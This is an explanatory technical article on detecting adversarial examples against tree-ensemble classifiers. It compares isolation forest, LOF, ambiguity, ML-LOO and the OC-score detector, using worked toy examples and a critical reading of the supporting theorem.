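# Detecting adversarial examples with outlier scores: detection rate, coverage and the fair comparison of detectors

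## What does a detector of adversarial examples do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model's correct prediction becomes wrong. A detector runs alongside the model and scores how unusual each input looks. If the score is too high, the system withholds the prediction. A detected attack then does no harm beyond a missing answer, but some ordinary inputs also look unusual, and the people who sent them get no answer either.

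The problem of adversarial examples is older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an efficient way to construct adversarial examples for neural networks. Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods. The face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, including some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

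### The three conditions

Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven, give the definition that most work on tree models shares. Write x for the original input, x̃ for the altered one and T for the model. Then x̃ is an adversarial example of x when

1. the distance ‖x̃ − x‖ is small under some norm (a rule for measuring distance),
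2. T(x) is the correct label for x, and
3. T(x̃) differs from T(x).

Condition 2 excludes ordinary errors, in which the model misclassifies a normal input that nobody has attacked. The list also assumes that the true label stays the same when x becomes x̃. If someone redraws a handwritten 2 until it is a 4, the model's prediction correctly changes. Condition 1 is meant to exclude such cases.

In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) define a small change from x to x̃ as ‖x̃ − x‖∞ < δ, where the user picks the limit δ. The left side is the l-infinity distance, the largest change in any single feature (a feature is one of the numbers that describe an input). For example, a lender's model might use two features of an applicant, income and existing debt, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If an applicant with income 0.40 and debt 0.70 submits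 0.43 and 0.65 instead, the changes are 0.03 and 0.05, so the l-infinity distance is 0.05. The straight-line distance would be about 0.058. The points within δ of the original form a square around it, or a box when there are more features. An attacker may change every feature by almost δ at once, which allows a wide range of changes to an image of 784 pixels.

Both KU Leuven papers on detection rescale every feature to the same range, because otherwise the same δ would mean a trivial change in one feature and an enormous one in another. Even on a common scale, a limit that looks small can allow a large change. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) measures changes to network traffic on a logarithmic scale, where a limit of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature and a limit of 0.5 lets them multiply it by about five. The norm also doesn't measure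 whether anyone could make the change in practice. Zaro therefore let the attacker change only 42 of the 82 features, since a person who sends traffic controls the size and timing of the packets but not the server's replies.

### Trees, leaves and networks

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests on single features, such as "is income below 0.42?". An input starts at the top, goes left or right after each test, and ends at a leaf, which holds an output value. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Random forests and XGBoost, a popular implementation of gradient boosting, are both tree ensembles, but they grow their trees differently. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) note in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* that such models remain a prominent choice for tabular data in health care and finance.

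Suppose the lender's ensemble has three trees with one test each:

| Tree | Test | Leaf value if yes | Leaf value if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | income < 0.42 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| 2 | debt < 0.68 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 3 | income < 0.20 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

The model predicts repayment when the sum is positive. The honest application (0.40, 0.70) reaches leaves worth −0.6, −0.3 and +0.2, for a sum of −0.7. Gradient boosting turns a sum s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the predicted probability of repayment is 0.33 and the model predicts a default. The altered application (0.43, 0.65) reaches leaves worth +0.5, +0.4 and +0.2, for a sum of 1.1, and the probability rises to 0.75. If the prediction of default was correct and the lender counts a distance of 0.05 as small, all three conditions hold.

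The output of an ensemble changes in steps. Raising income from 0.30 to 0.41 would have had no effect, but raising it further to 0.42 changes a leaf. In the example, two of the three leaves changed, and the OC-score, the KU Leuven group's own detector score, counts such differences. Real ensembles are larger, with between 50 and 100 trees in the group's 2023 experiments.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's outputs using learned weights, then applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers that a layer's units, or neurons, produce for a given input are called the layer's activations.

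### Kinds of attack

The attacks described so far happen after training. NIST calls them evasion attacks and separates them from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training. The distinction matters because many detectors judge an input by comparing it with the training data, and so rely on those data being clean.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In the lender's case, that means knowing the table above, including the values 0.42 and 0.68. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a probability or just a label. Even so, according to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its learned values.

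"White-box" can mean different things. NIST's definition includes adaptive attacks, which also use knowledge of the defence. In *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, the 2023 ECML PKDD version of the KU Leuven study, Devos, Perini and colleagues mean only that the attacker has access to the model's structure. An attack can be white-box in that sense without taking the detector into account.

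The last distinction is between low-confidence and high-confidence mistakes. For a model with two classes, confidence is 0.5 + |0.5 − p|, where p is the predicted probability of one of them, so it runs from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1. The smallest change that fools the lender is to raise income to exactly 0.42, a distance of 0.02, which gives a repayment probability of 0.60. With a distance of 0.03, an attacker can also bring debt below 0.68 and reach 0.75. The same thing happens at full scale. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change often stop just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, while attacks that change the output as much as possible within a fixed δ produce high-confidence errors. A detector that relies on low confidence in the model's output catches the first kind much more easily.

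### A second output beside the prediction

Devos and colleagues describe the predicted class as the model's primary output and their score as a secondary one, a description that suits detectors in general. For each input, the system computes a prediction and a detector score, then compares the score with a threshold that the operator set beforehand. If the score is above the threshold, the system flags the input and gives no prediction. Otherwise, it accepts the input and releases the prediction. Machine-learning researchers call this arrangement learning with a reject option, and they also use it for non-adversarial inputs that the model handles badly.

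The operator decides what happens to a flagged input. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing webpages that sent the pages it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images and had not run any optimisation.

The operator can choose a threshold without having seen any attacks. Zaro's classifiers detect network intrusions rather than adversarial examples, but the same procedure applies. Zaro set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on benign traffic reserved for this purpose, so that about 1% of normal traffic would be flagged. On other benign traffic from a random split, the false alarm rate stayed within 0.1 percentage points of that target. On traffic from later in the recordings, it rose to between 1.4% and 1.6% for the three models that Zaro tested this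 way, so a threshold can become at least slightly less accurate over time. The procedure controls only the false alarm rate, because the number of attacks the threshold catches depends on which attacks occur.

Two numbers describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. The 2022 preprint from KU Leuven mostly used test sets of 2,500 normal inputs and 500 adversarial examples. With invented results for a set of that size, the counts might be:

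| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 2,375 | 125 | 2,500 |
| Adversarial examples | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Coverage is the share of normal inputs that the system accepts, here 2,375 / 2,500 = 95%. It equals one minus the false positive rate, which is 5%. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the system flags, here 400 / 500 = 80%. A threshold and its two rates make up an operating point. Lowering the threshold can only add to the flagged inputs, so the detection rate never falls and coverage never rises. Plotting the two rates at every threshold gives the curve that researchers use to compare detectors.

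Normal inputs in the top row include those that the model gets wrong. Refusing one of these lowers coverage as much as refusing one that the model gets right, even though the user is probably better off without the wrong answer. The definitions don't determine where to put the threshold, which is a practical decision. In the preprint, Devos and colleagues say that a limitation of their method is that setting a threshold may be difficult, and they add that acceptable performance depends on the use.

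"Coverage" has a second meaning in work on adversarial examples. In software testing, it means how much of a program the tests exercise. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks and measures which neurons, or which ranges of activation, an input or a set of inputs exercises. This is unrelated to the share of inputs accepted, which is what coverage means in the table. A detector that computes its score from neuron coverage can have high or low coverage in the table's sense.

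### Detection, robust training and verification

Detection leaves the model unchanged. The other two main responses to evasion attacks are to train a model that is harder to fool and to prove how much an attacker must change an input to fool the existing model.

The best-known form of robust training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. For neural networks, one finds such examples by following gradients, which describe how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. A tree ensemble has no useful gradient because its output changes in steps. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) instead describes using a black-box attack to generate altered copies of the training data, then retraining on the mixture. For XGBoost, this raised the paper's robustness measure from 0.372 to 0.755 on a phishing dataset, but by only 0.075 on a network traffic dataset.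 Other methods change how each tree chooses its tests. Gerlach and colleagues write that, whatever the method, robust models typically lose some accuracy on normal inputs and take longer to train.

Formal verification determines whether any change to an input within a limit δ would alter a trained model's prediction. It can give exact answers for tree ensembles, but generally not for state-of-the-art neural networks. These exact answers take a lot of computation. The underlying search problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large cases, and Gerlach and colleagues found that solving time grew exponentially or nearly so with both the depth and the number of trees. Verification also only shows the owner how fragile the model is, without making it more robust.

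Exact verification could in principle be used as a detector. If x̃ lies within δ of an original that the model labels differently, then a check at x̃ with limit δ must find that original, and the system could refuse the input. The detection rate for attacks within δ would be 100%. But the same check would also refuse every normal input that lies within δ of a change in prediction, and it would have to solve a hard search problem while the user waits. The scores that Devos and colleagues compared usually take well under a millisecond per input, but they don't guarantee detection.

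A detector appeals to someone with a model already in service mostly because it requires no retraining and leaves predictions on accepted inputs unchanged. The drawback is that it refuses some inputs, but the operator can adjust this afterwards by moving the threshold, whereas recovering accuracy lost in robust training requires training again. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) also treats detection as a complement to robust models. The 2023 KU Leuven experiments support this, since ensembles trained with GROOT, a method for growing robust trees, still benefited from a detector. Fooling these ensembles took larger changes to the inputs, which left some of the adversarial examples looking like ordinary outliers.

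NIST is less hopeful about detection. It lists adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing (predicting the most likely answer under added random noise) as the defences that have held up. It omits detection because it considers detecting adversarial examples as difficult as building a defence against them. That judgement is based largely on attackers who design their attack around the defence. Against attackers who do not know about the detector, giving up a few per cent of coverage may still be worthwhile, particularly for an owner who cannot retrain the model.

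## How do general outlier scores and model uncertainty flag an input?

A detector can flag an input without using the model's internals. Isolation forest and local outlier factor (LOF), two of the scores that Devos and colleagues compared with their own, measure how far an input lies from the training data and don't depend on the model's predictions. Ambiguity and ML-LOO use only the probability that the model assigns to a class.

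### Isolation forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008. Their longer account, *Isolation-based Anomaly Detection*, starts from the idea that anomalies are "few and different", so random cuts through the data soon separate them from everything else. An isolation forest consists of trees, but it makes no predictions and is separate from any ensemble under attack. *RIFT* (2026) describes how to grow one tree:

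1. Draw a random subsample of n training points.
2. Pick a feature at random, then pick a split value at random between that feature's smallest and largest values in the subsample.
3. Send the points below the split value to one side and the rest to the other. Repeat step 2 on each side until every point is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

The path length h(x) of an input x is the number of splits it passes on the way to a leaf, and E(h(x)) is the average over all trees. The score is

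s(x) = 2^(−E(h(x)) / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n.

Here H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is close to ln k + 0.5772 for large k. The quantity c(n) is the expected depth in a random tree with n points, so an input with that depth scores 0.5. The score approaches 1 for inputs that very few splits isolate. *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020) suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold, but an operator who wants a particular coverage would instead set the threshold from the scores of normal inputs.

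Suppose the lender's records contain five past applicants, with incomes of 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.90, and ignore debt for now. With probability two-thirds, the first split falls between 0.50 and 0.90 and isolates the applicant at 0.90. Over all possible trees, the average depth at 0.90 is 1.38. Since c(5) = 2.57, the score is 2^(−1.38/2.57) = 0.69. The honest applicant from the earlier example, whose income is 0.40, has an average depth of 3.14 and a score of 0.43. After the attacker changes 0.40 to 0.43, the depth is 3.19 and the score is 0.42, so the altered application looks very slightly more ordinary than the honest one.

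In *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, Pelletier (2024) proved that the isolation forest finds geometrically isolated points and that, with large samples, it detects the distribution's support, the region where normal inputs can occur. It would therefore not flag an adversarial example inside that region. Pelletier also found that, with large samples, the method misses dense clusters of anomalies in the data, whereas *Isolation-based Anomaly Detection* had claimed that path length picks out both clustered and scattered anomalies. The forest could therefore miss attacks if someone had added many similar ones to the training data. Sparse contamination does little harm, according to Pelletier.

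Another weakness of isolation forests is that they are less sensitive than nearest-neighbour detectors to anomalies in the middle of the data, as *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) found. An input moved from one class towards another could plausibly become an anomaly of this kind.

### Local outlier factor

*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, to handle data in which some regions are much denser than others. Its example has a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. If the stray point is closer to the tight cluster than points in the loose cluster are to each other, no single distance cutoff can flag it without also flagging the loose cluster.

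The user chooses a number of neighbours k. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The k-distance of a training point o is the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. The reachability distance from x to o is max{k-distance(o), d(x, o)}, where d is the ordinary distance. Taking the maximum stops very short distances from making the density jump about.
3. The local density of x is 1 divided by the mean reachability distance from x to its k nearest neighbours.
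4. LOF(x) is the mean local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of x.

An LOF near 1 means that the local density at x is about the same as at its neighbours, and a large LOF means that it is much lower. With k = 2, each of the four incomes from 0.30 to 0.50 has a local density of 8. The applicant at 0.90 has reachability distances of 0.40 and 0.45, so its density is 1/0.425 = 2.35 and its LOF is 8/2.35 = 3.4. For the altered income of 0.43, the nearest neighbours are 0.45 and 0.50, with k-distances of 0.10 and 0.15. Both exceed the actual distances, so they are used as the reachability distances, which gives a density of 1/0.125 = 8 and an LOF of exactly 1.

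| Income | Average depth | Isolation forest score | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (honest) | 3.14 | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| 0.43 (altered) | 3.19 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 (unusual) | 1.38 | 0.69 | 3.4 |

Breunig and colleagues proved that this behaviour is general. A point is deep inside a cluster if its neighbours and their neighbours all belong to the cluster too. The LOF of such a point lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, where 1 + ε is the ratio of the largest to the smallest reachability distance in the cluster. Among the four ordinary incomes, these distances run from 0.10 to 0.20, so the limits are 0.5 and 2. An altered input that stays deep inside a cluster therefore keeps an LOF within such limits, even if the alteration changes the model's prediction.

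### When is an adversarial example an outlier?

Using an outlier detector against attacks assumes that adversarial examples come from a different distribution than normal inputs. They may well, but by definition each one also lies close to a normal input. Whether the detector can flag it therefore depends on how large the change is compared with the usual distance between data points.

Devos and colleagues measured how far they had to move an input to fool each model. Against XGBoost, the median l-infinity distance to the closest adversarial example was 0.0021 on the spambase dataset and 0.032 on phoneme, with every feature scaled to the range 0 to 1. They then generated stronger attacks by allowing changes of up to two and five times the median. Isolation forest and LOF mostly did poorly, but they detected the strongest attacks on the phoneme, covtype and ijcnn1 datasets.

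Covtype, one of these three datasets, has 54 features, and higgs, which is not among them, has 33, so the preprint is not quite right to describe the three as the datasets with the fewest features. The size of the change fits the results better than the number of features does. Among the six non-image datasets, these three have the largest median distances for XGBoost (0.032, 0.014 and 0.017), while the other three have medians of 0.0051 or less. The number of features probably matters too, because the outlier detectors struggled with the two image datasets even though their medians are 0.032 and 0.016. An isolation tree that picks among 784 pixels at random will seldom test the few that an attacker has altered.

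The same reasoning explains why outlier detectors do better when the model is robust. On covtype, the median distance to the closest adversarial example rose from 0.014 for XGBoost to 0.5 for ensembles trained with GROOT. Even the smallest change that fools the GROOT ensembles is therefore typically large, at half a feature's range.

Attackers who don't have to stay near a normal input are much easier to find. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied poisoning attacks that add points to the training data. They mixed two attack points with 40 legitimate ones from each of three datasets, and isolation forest gave the attack points the highest outlier scores every time. The attack algorithm had pushed its points outwards to do as much damage as possible. When the attack had to stay within a fixed distance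 of the existing data, its points usually lost their top rank, but tighter limits also made the attack weaker.

Outlier scores are also well suited to adversarial patches, which cover a small part of an image but may change that part drastically. The defence in *ODDR* (2023) cuts the image into overlapping fragments and uses an isolation forest to find those that differ most from the rest. Because it compares fragments of the same image, the size of the patch relative to the whole image matters less. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) instead applies an isolation forest to features extracted from normal inputs, in the hope that a change too small to notice in the raw input will be larger in the features.

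### Ambiguity

The ambiguity score ignores where the input lies and looks only at how sure the model is. For a model with two classes,

ambig(x) = 1 − |2p − 1|,

where p is the predicted probability of the positive class. The score is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. It equals twice the gap between the model's confidence and 1.

Using model uncertainty to flag an input assumes that the model will be unsure about an adversarial example. This usually holds for attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. In the lender's case, the smallest change that works has an ambiguity of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the honest application. The stronger attack, which also lowers debt, has an ambiguity of only 0.50, so a threshold of 0.70 would catch the weaker attack but miss the stronger one.

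On phoneme, a dataset with five features, Devos and colleagues found a mean ambiguity of 0.017 for normal inputs, 0.68 for the closest adversarial examples and 0.008 for the attacks with the largest changes. These figures correspond to a mean model confidence of about 99%, 66% and 99.6%. Ambiguity separated the closest adversarial examples from normal inputs well. But the model was on average more confident about the attacks with the largest changes than about normal inputs, and a random normal input was more likely than not to look more suspicious than one of these attacks. Reversing the score to flag confident predictions wouldn't help much, because it would refuse most normal inputs and let the closest attacks through.

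Large changes don't always produce confident mistakes. On ijcnn1 and on mnist2v4 (images of handwritten 2s and 4s), ambiguity still detected most attacks on random forests and GROOT ensembles. One likely reason is that a random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so the attacker has to make nearly all of them predict the wrong class to bring that class's probability close to 1.

Ambiguity and an outlier detector can make up for each other's weaknesses only if the high-confidence attacks are also far from the data. In the preprint's image examples, they often were not. XGBoost was very confident in its wrong answers even when the altered pixels were hard to make out.

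### ML-LOO

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked instead at how the prediction depends on each feature. Their method, ML-LOO, builds on leave-one-out attribution: set one feature to zero, record how much the predicted probability changes, restore the feature and move on to the next. The version that Devos and colleagues used for tree ensembles is

mlloo(x) = std over k of { p(x) − p(x₍ₖ₎) },

where x₍ₖ₎ is x with feature k set to zero and std is the standard deviation. An input with 784 features requires 785 predictions.

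The assumption is that these changes are more uneven for adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues observed this on image classifiers and conjectured that attacks tend to push inputs into unstable regions, where the model's output depends heavily on a few features. The lender's three-tree model behaves in the same way:

| Application (income, debt) | p | p with income = 0 | p with debt = 0 | ML-LOO | Ambiguity |
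|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.40, 0.70) | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Smallest attack (0.42, 0.70) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Stronger attack (0.43, 0.65) | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

For the honest application, the two changes in p are +0.18 and −0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Both attacks score higher than the honest application, including the one that ambiguity would miss, but the stronger attack scores lower than the weaker one.

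When the model is more confident, the score can fall almost to zero. Suppose that setting a feature to zero lowers the sum of the leaf values by 1.5. If the sum was 0.4, the probability drops from 0.60 to 0.25. If the sum was 6, it drops only from 0.998 to 0.989. When all the changes are tiny, their spread is tiny too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the spread only at the model's output fails on high-confidence attacks, as do several competing detectors.

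The choice of zero also matters. In an image, zero usually means a black pixel. In a table scaled from 0 to 1, it means the lowest value in the data, so "removing" an applicant's income by setting it to zero gives them the lowest income on record. The score may then partly reflect how the model treats extreme values, which has little to do with whether anyone tampered with the input.

To catch confident mistakes, Yang and colleagues extended the method to the middle layers of a neural network, where they found that signs of uncertainty remain. The "ML" in ML-LOO stands for "multi-layer". They calculate the spread for many neurons and combine the results with a logistic regression fitted to known adversarial and normal images. In one test, they fitted the detector to attacks of mixed confidence on a classifier of small colour photographs. At 95% coverage, it flagged 94% of new high-confidence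 attacks but only 21% of low-confidence ones, so the extension helped most where the output alone is least informative. The extension also needs adversarial examples for fitting, which the simple score doesn't. A tree ensemble has no middle layers, so Devos and colleagues could test only the output-level score, without the extension meant to catch confident mistakes.

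## How can the leaves an input reaches reveal an attack?

To make a prediction, a tree ensemble first finds the leaf that the input reaches in each tree, and a detector can use these leaves. Devos and colleagues call the ordered list of these leaves the input's output configuration. In the lender's ensemble, let leaf 1 be the "yes" leaf of each tree and leaf 2 the "no" leaf. The honest application (0.40, 0.70) has the output configuration (1, 2, 2), and the altered application (0.43, 0.65) has (2, 1, 2).

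Each output configuration corresponds to a box in the space of inputs. For (1, 2, 2), the box contains every application with an income from 0.20 up to 0.42 and a debt of at least 0.68. All inputs in a box get the same prediction, and the boxes fill the space without overlapping. Three trees with two leaves each could have eight combinations, but the lender's ensemble has only six output configurations, because no income is both below 0.20 and at least 0.42.

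Since the output configuration determines the prediction, an attack must change at least one leaf to succeed. But normal inputs also differ in the leaves they reach, so a detector has to distinguish suspicious differences from ordinary ones.

### Configurations that never occur in training

The number of output configurations grows quickly with the number of trees. Devos and colleagues counted them for small XGBoost ensembles on the California housing dataset, which has eight features and about 20,600 examples. No tree had a depth of more than 5. Each example has exactly one output configuration, so at most 20,600 of them can occur in the data:

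| Trees | Output configurations | Share that cannot occur in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62,248 | at least 67% |
| 7 | 173,826 | at least 88% |
| 8 | 385,214 | at least 95% |

A tree of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves, so eight such trees allow up to 32⁸, or about a trillion, combinations of leaves. Almost all of these are impossible, but there are still nearly 19 possible combinations for every example. The group's main experiments on this dataset used 100 trees.

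They hypothesize that adversarial examples exploit these gaps. Tree learners choose splits that separate the classes, so most leaves favour one class, and a correctly classified input mostly reaches leaves that favour its own class. An attacker makes a small change to the input so that it reaches some leaves that favour the other class instead. Hardly any training example may share the resulting combination of leaves, even though the input still looks ordinary.

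The detector measures how far an input's output configuration is from the nearest one in the training data. A configuration that never occurred in training isn't suspicious on its own, because so many are possible that a new normal input will often have one too.

### Computing the OC-score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the correctly classified training examples, or a sample of them, through the ensemble and record their output configurations. Keep a separate reference set R_c for each class c.
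2. For a new input x, find the predicted class ŷ and the output configuration o = OC(x).
3. For each o′ in R_ŷ, count the trees in which o and o′ have different leaves. This count is the Hamming distance h(o, o′).
4. Take the smallest count as the OC-score.

With M trees, and with lₘ and l′ₘ for the leaves of o and o′ in tree m, the formula is

OC-score(x) = min { h(o, o′) : o′ ∈ R_ŷ }, where h(o, o′) = Σₘ 1[lₘ ≠ l′ₘ].

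The term 1[lₘ ≠ l′ₘ] is 1 if the two leaves differ and 0 if they are the same, and the sum runs over all M trees.

Take an ensemble of five trees and three reference examples of the predicted class. A normal input reaches the leaves (3, 1, 4, 2, 5), and an attacked input that gets the same prediction reaches (3, 4, 2, 6, 1):

| Reference example | Distance from the normal input | Distance from the attacked input |
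|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2, 2, 5) | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 2, 4, 2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 4, 3, 5) | 2 | 5 |
| **OC-score** | **1** | **3** |

A threshold of 2 would accept the normal input and flag the attacked one. Three of the attacked input's five leaves appear in the reference set, but no single reference example shares more than two of them.

The restriction to the predicted class matters because an attacked input still resembles its original, which belongs to another class. Suppose the original and a training example of its class both reached (2, 4, 2, 6, 3). A search over all classes would find this example at a distance of 2, which is too small to exceed the threshold, so the attack would go undetected. Leaving out misclassified training examples probably helps for a similar reason, since their leaves mostly favour the wrong class.

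An example in the reference set is its own nearest neighbour, so it scores 0. An operator who set the threshold from these scores would refuse far too many new inputs, and should use the scores of other normal inputs instead. The score is also a whole number from 0 to M, which limits the choice of operating points. If 92% of normal inputs score 3 or less and 97% score 4 or less, no threshold gives a coverage of 95%.

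Long before this detector, Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, defined the proximity of two examples as the proportion of trees in which they reach the same leaf. If two examples have proximity q, their Hamming distance is M(1 − q), so the normal input above has a proximity of 0.8 to its nearest reference example. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) explains that proximity reflects similarity that matters for the prediction task, because the trees' splits are chosen for that task. Other researchers had used such distances for clustering and explaining predictions, but Devos and colleagues knew of no earlier use for detecting adversarial examples.

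The Hamming distance ignores the values in the leaves, so it treats two leaves with almost the same value as no more alike than two that favour opposite classes. The OC-score therefore does not measure the model's confidence, and it can be high even for a confident prediction.

### Adversarial changes compared with random ones

In the supplement to their preprint, Devos and colleagues checked whether attacks change more of the leaves an input reaches than random changes of the same size do. In each of five folds, they took 100 correctly classified test examples and made two altered versions of each. One version had an adversarial change that flipped the prediction, and the other had a random change that affected the same number of features and had the same l-infinity distance. They then counted the leaves that differed from those the original example reached.

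Overall, the adversarial changes altered many more of the leaves an input reached than the random changes did. The gap widened as the researchers allowed larger changes. It was smaller for datasets with few features, such as phoneme, because a random change there is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use.

The researchers recognise that part of this result is unavoidable, because an attack must change leaves to flip the prediction. Suppose the leaf values for the original input sum to −6 and those within any one tree differ by at most 0.5. Each new leaf then raises the sum by at most 0.5, so the attacker needs at least 12 new leaves to reach zero. A random change has no such minimum. The attacker may need very few new leaves when the model is less certain or when single trees have large leaf values, and needed only one in the lender's case.

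The check also measured the distance from the original input, whereas the OC-score measures the distance to the nearest reference example of the predicted class. If an attack changed every leaf to match a reference example of the other class, the distance from the original input would be as large as possible, but the OC-score would be 0. The experiment therefore supports the claim that small adversarial changes have large effects on the leaves, but it doesn't establish that the resulting output configurations are unusual.

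### What does Theorem 1 prove?

In the 2023 paper, Devos and colleagues added a theorem about average scores. It uses three definitions:

- The probability P(o) of an output configuration o is the probability that a random normal input falls in its box.
- An output configuration is unlikely if P(o) < ε, for some chosen small number ε.
- An unlikely output configuration o_ε is unusual if its surroundings are also sparse. For every distance w up to M, a normal input must be no more likely to fall within w leaves of o_ε than within w leaves of an output configuration o that isn't unlikely:

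P(⋃ {box(o′) : h(o′, o_ε) ≤ w}) ≤ P(⋃ {box(o′) : h(o′, o) ≤ w}).

The third definition is needed because a rarely visited box may have frequently visited neighbours. An input in such a box would be only one or two leaves away from a reference example and would get a low score.

The paper makes two assumptions. The first, split-uniqueness, is that no two splits in the ensemble are identical, so crossing one split value changes the leaf in only one tree. The second is that adversarial examples use unusual output configurations. Theorem 1 then states that inputs with unlikely output configurations have a higher expected OC-score than the rest:

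E[OC-score(x)] < E[OC-score(x_ε)],

where x is a random normal input whose output configuration isn't unlikely and x_ε is a random normal input whose output configuration is. Both averages also run over the random choice of the reference set.

A simplified argument shows why this should be true. Ignore the division into classes, and let the reference set consist of n independent normal inputs. Write q_w for the probability that one of them falls within w leaves of x. The score exceeds w only if all n of them miss this neighbourhood, which has probability (1 − q_w)ⁿ. For a whole-number score between 0 and M, adding up these probabilities gives the expected value:

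E[OC-score(x)] = Σ (1 − q_w)ⁿ, for w from 0 to M − 1.

For an unusual output configuration, q_w is smaller than for a common one at w = 0 and no larger at any other distance, so the expected score is higher. With 1,000 reference examples, the probability that the score exceeds 1 is less than 1% if q₁ is 0.005 and 61% if q₁ is 0.0005.

This version of the argument doesn't need split-uniqueness, which real ensembles can easily violate. For example, a binary feature allows only one useful split, so two trees that test this feature will usually share it. The second assumption is much more important, because if "unusual" means that reference examples are scarce at every distance, a higher expected distance to the nearest one follows almost immediately.

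The theorem is only about normal inputs, since both x and x_ε are normal. Applying it to adversarial examples requires the assumption that they use unusual output configurations. The theorem also doesn't compare attacks with normal inputs as a whole, since some normal inputs have unlikely output configurations too. In a large ensemble, nearly every box may have a tiny probability, including the boxes that normal inputs usually fall in. The detector would wrongly refuse normal inputs with unusual output configurations, and the theorem doesn't limit how many there are.

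Even if attacks do have a higher average score, this doesn't determine the detection rate at a given coverage. Consider two invented cases with 50 trees. In both, normal inputs have a mean score of 3 and adversarial examples have a mean score of 6:

| | Normal inputs | Adversarial examples | Detection rate at a threshold of 3 | Coverage at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | all score 3 | all score 6 | 100% | 100% |
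| Case B | 90% score 2, 10% score 12 | 90% score 2, 10% score 42 | 10% | 90% |

Case A is perfect detection. In case B, the detector flags 10% of the attacks and 10% of the normal inputs, so at this threshold it does no better than refusing inputs at random.

Later work has overstated the theorem. *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, presents it as a lemma in which every adversarial example is further from its nearest reference example than any normal input is. The ROC AUC is the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting half, so it would always be 1 if the lemma were true. *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, by the same two researchers, proposes a rival detector and reports an ROC AUC of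 only 0.38 for the OC-score on a random forest of 25 trees. If that measurement is right, attacks on this forest tended to score lower than normal inputs, and the assumption that they use unusual output configurations probably failed.

### Cost and the size of the reference set

The time to compute one OC-score grows with the number of trees times the number of reference examples. For covtype, the full reference set has about 417,000 examples and the ensemble has 80 trees, so searching the whole set takes 33 million leaf comparisons, or roughly half as many if the search covers only the predicted class. Devos and colleagues measured an average of 0.97 milliseconds per input on this dataset in the preprint.

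They reached this speed with SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. If a tree has at most 256 leaves, a leaf's number fits in a single byte. The reference set then becomes a table of bytes with one row per example and one column per tree, and the processor can handle 32 rows together:

1. Load the leaf numbers of 32 reference examples in the first tree and compare them all with the new input's leaf.
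2. Add 1 to the running count of each example whose leaf differs.
3. Repeat for the other trees, which gives 32 Hamming distances.
4. Keep the smallest distances found so far and move on to the next 32 examples.

The running counts are also stored as single bytes, so the method handles at most 255 trees. With 256 trees, a count of 256 would wrap round to 0, so an input that differed from a reference example in every tree would look identical to it. Two-byte numbers remove both limits but make the search about half as fast.

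The preparation takes little time. Encoding the reference set for covtype took 4.1 seconds, while building the LOF detector on the same data took 55 minutes.

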